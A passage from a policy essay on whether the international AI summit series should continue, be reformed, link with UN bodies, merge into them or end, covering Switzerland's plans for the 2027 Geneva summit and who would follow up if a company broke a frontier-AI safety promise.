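The work continued, but more slowly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material in 2012, 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018. The count was still 22 in 2023. At the IAEA's 2024 conference, ministers could not agree on a declaration, and the co-presidents issued their own statement.

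The end of the summits is only one possible reason. Governments had dealt with many of the easier cases first, and Russia had stayed away from the 2016 summit. Even so, presidents plausibly did things for a meeting with other presidents that they would not have done for an IAEA conference.

The AI summits would be harder to close well than the Nuclear Security Summits were. The IAEA already had experts, a budget and decades of experience with nuclear material when it took on part of those summits' work. Some of the AI summits' work could also go to existing bodies, such as the Scientific Panel for evidence and the OECD for incident reports. But no body that includes China is an obvious choice to take on a plan for companies' promises on frontier AI. Leaders could still write such a plan if they first created or strengthened a body to carry it out.

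If the AI series stopped for lack of a host, nobody would write any action plans. The 2028 summit in the Emirates would be a sensible place to end it deliberately, since the series has no named host after that. By then, governments should also know whether the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel have survived the Compact review. If leaders closed the series in Geneva in June 2027, they would hand work to two UN bodies whose future was still undecided.

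Ending the summits would also affect the meetings held around them. Alanoca and Okolo report that such meetings, such as AI Safety Connect and the Global South AI Research Colloquium, have become more established venues for people left out of the official programme. These meetings could move to another conference, but few attract as many ministers as the summits do.

### What Switzerland is planning

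The June 2027 summit will take place at Palexpo in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress for all, and to make sure that people use it responsibly and safely. These look similar to the two tracks in the Oxford memo, but Switzerland has not announced a separate membership for either. The government has kept the framework open so that it can respond to new developments, which is sensible in a fast-moving field but makes it hard to predict what the summit will produce.

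Fabiola Gianotti, the Swiss government's delegate for the summit, will bring in senior participants and suggest initiatives and outcomes. She ran the physics laboratory CERN for two full terms, so she has experience of an institution with a treaty, funding from member states and a permanent staff, all of which the summit series lacks. However, her role gives her no authority over later hosts.

A series of consultations called "Road to Geneva", open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society, will lead up to the summit. ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event* describes the first as a smaller, invitation-only roundtable in Zurich on 1 April 2026, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. Partnership on AI also planned regular online meetings from the spring of 2026 to give the Swiss organisers recommendations. Outsiders have therefore had a chance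 to influence the agenda more than a year before the summit, but so far the organisers have not promised to show what they did with the advice.

Swiss officials have described closer ties with the UN than their official plans include. In New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*, Switzerland presented Geneva as a permanent "anchor" for AI governance and linked this to the UN bodies already in the city. At the same session, Brazil argued that only the UN could provide an inclusive structure, and the Netherlands promised to work through the Global Digital Compact and the Scientific Panel. But the Swiss Federal Office's announcement names no UN co-host and mentions international organisations only as participants, with no part in running the summit.

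Switzerland could link the two processes without merging them, because the second Global Dialogue ends in New York on 4 May, almost seven weeks before the Geneva summit. If governments agreed in New York on, say, a common form for reporting AI incidents, Switzerland could invite the leading companies to adopt it in Geneva and tell the Compact review how they responded. Every country would have had a chance to discuss the form at the UN, and the summit would bring in the companies. Seven weeks is very little time for company lawyers to approve anything, so Swiss officials would need to start talking to companies before the New York session.

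### What if a company broke its promise?

Suppose a company promises at a summit to test whether each new model could help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model whose safeguards fail. After a rival announces a launch, the company releases its own model with half the tests unfinished and tells the public it followed its safety framework.

An employee, a journalist or an independent tester would probably be the first to notice a problem at an AI company, whatever happened to the summits. None of the proposals would immediately give anyone the right to enter the company and inspect its records. They differ more in who would take up the complaint.

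| Future of the summits | Who would take it up | What they could do | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | Watchdogs and perhaps the next host | Publish the failure and raise it at the next summit | The host may prefer not to embarrass a guest |
| Reform | The permanent office and the core group | Ask for an explanation at the next interim meeting | The company's home government may defend it |
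| Link | The forum that received the promise | Warn the other forums | Each may expect another to act |
| Merge | A UN evaluator, if governments create one | Examine the evidence and publish a finding | The evaluator may have no access |
| End | Regulators and the bodies that inherit the work | Request a new report or use existing law | The promise may not carry over |

Under the present arrangement, a tracker such as Partnership on AI can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company completed a confidential test. Large AI companies are also among Partnership on AI's partners. The next summit host could ask the company to explain itself, but it might have to wait a year to do so, and it would probably want the same company to appear at its summit.

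Reform would make the biggest difference to the follow-up. A permanent office would have the exact wording of the promise and could write to the company the same week. At the next interim meeting, the company would have to answer in front of most of the governments whose markets it cares about. The company might still refuse to hand over its records, and the office's few staff could not repeat the tests themselves. They would need help from one of the testing institutes, which would need access to the model.

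If the forums were only linked, they could pass the complaint around without resolving it. The summit host might refer it to the OECD, which publishes companies' reports without verifying them, and the OECD might refer it to a national institute. A common definition of an incident would help if it covered broken promises. Many definitions would exclude this example because they require harm, and the model has not yet harmed anyone.

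If the summits merged into the UN, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the independent oversight that Guterres proposed. An evaluator with access could discover the unfinished tests and publish that finding, which would help countries that can't test models themselves. Without access, the UN would probably know only what the press had reported. Because the framework would not be a treaty, a company that ignored the finding would not be breaking international law.

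Ending the summits could leave no body responsible for following up on the promises companies made at them. A company might argue that a new body has no right to ask about a promise made at a summit series that has ended. A good action plan would ask each company to renew its promises to the body taking over, though a company might choose milder wording when it did so.

Regulators could act in all five cases if the broken promise also broke the law. California could seek a fine if the company had not followed its published framework, and the European Commission could use its powers over models sold in the EU. It is less certain that the US federal government would help. In September 2026, President Trump had several technology executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

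Mottley suggested another possibility in Bridgetown. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados could, without permission from a summit or the UN, put the safety promise in the same contract, stop using the model when it learned about the tests, and perhaps recover its money.

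A country with fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power on its own, but Caribbean governments could negotiate together. The contract would protect them only as customers, though. Mottley also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A bank that had never bought anything from the company would have no contract to rely on, so it would need a law that made the company liable.
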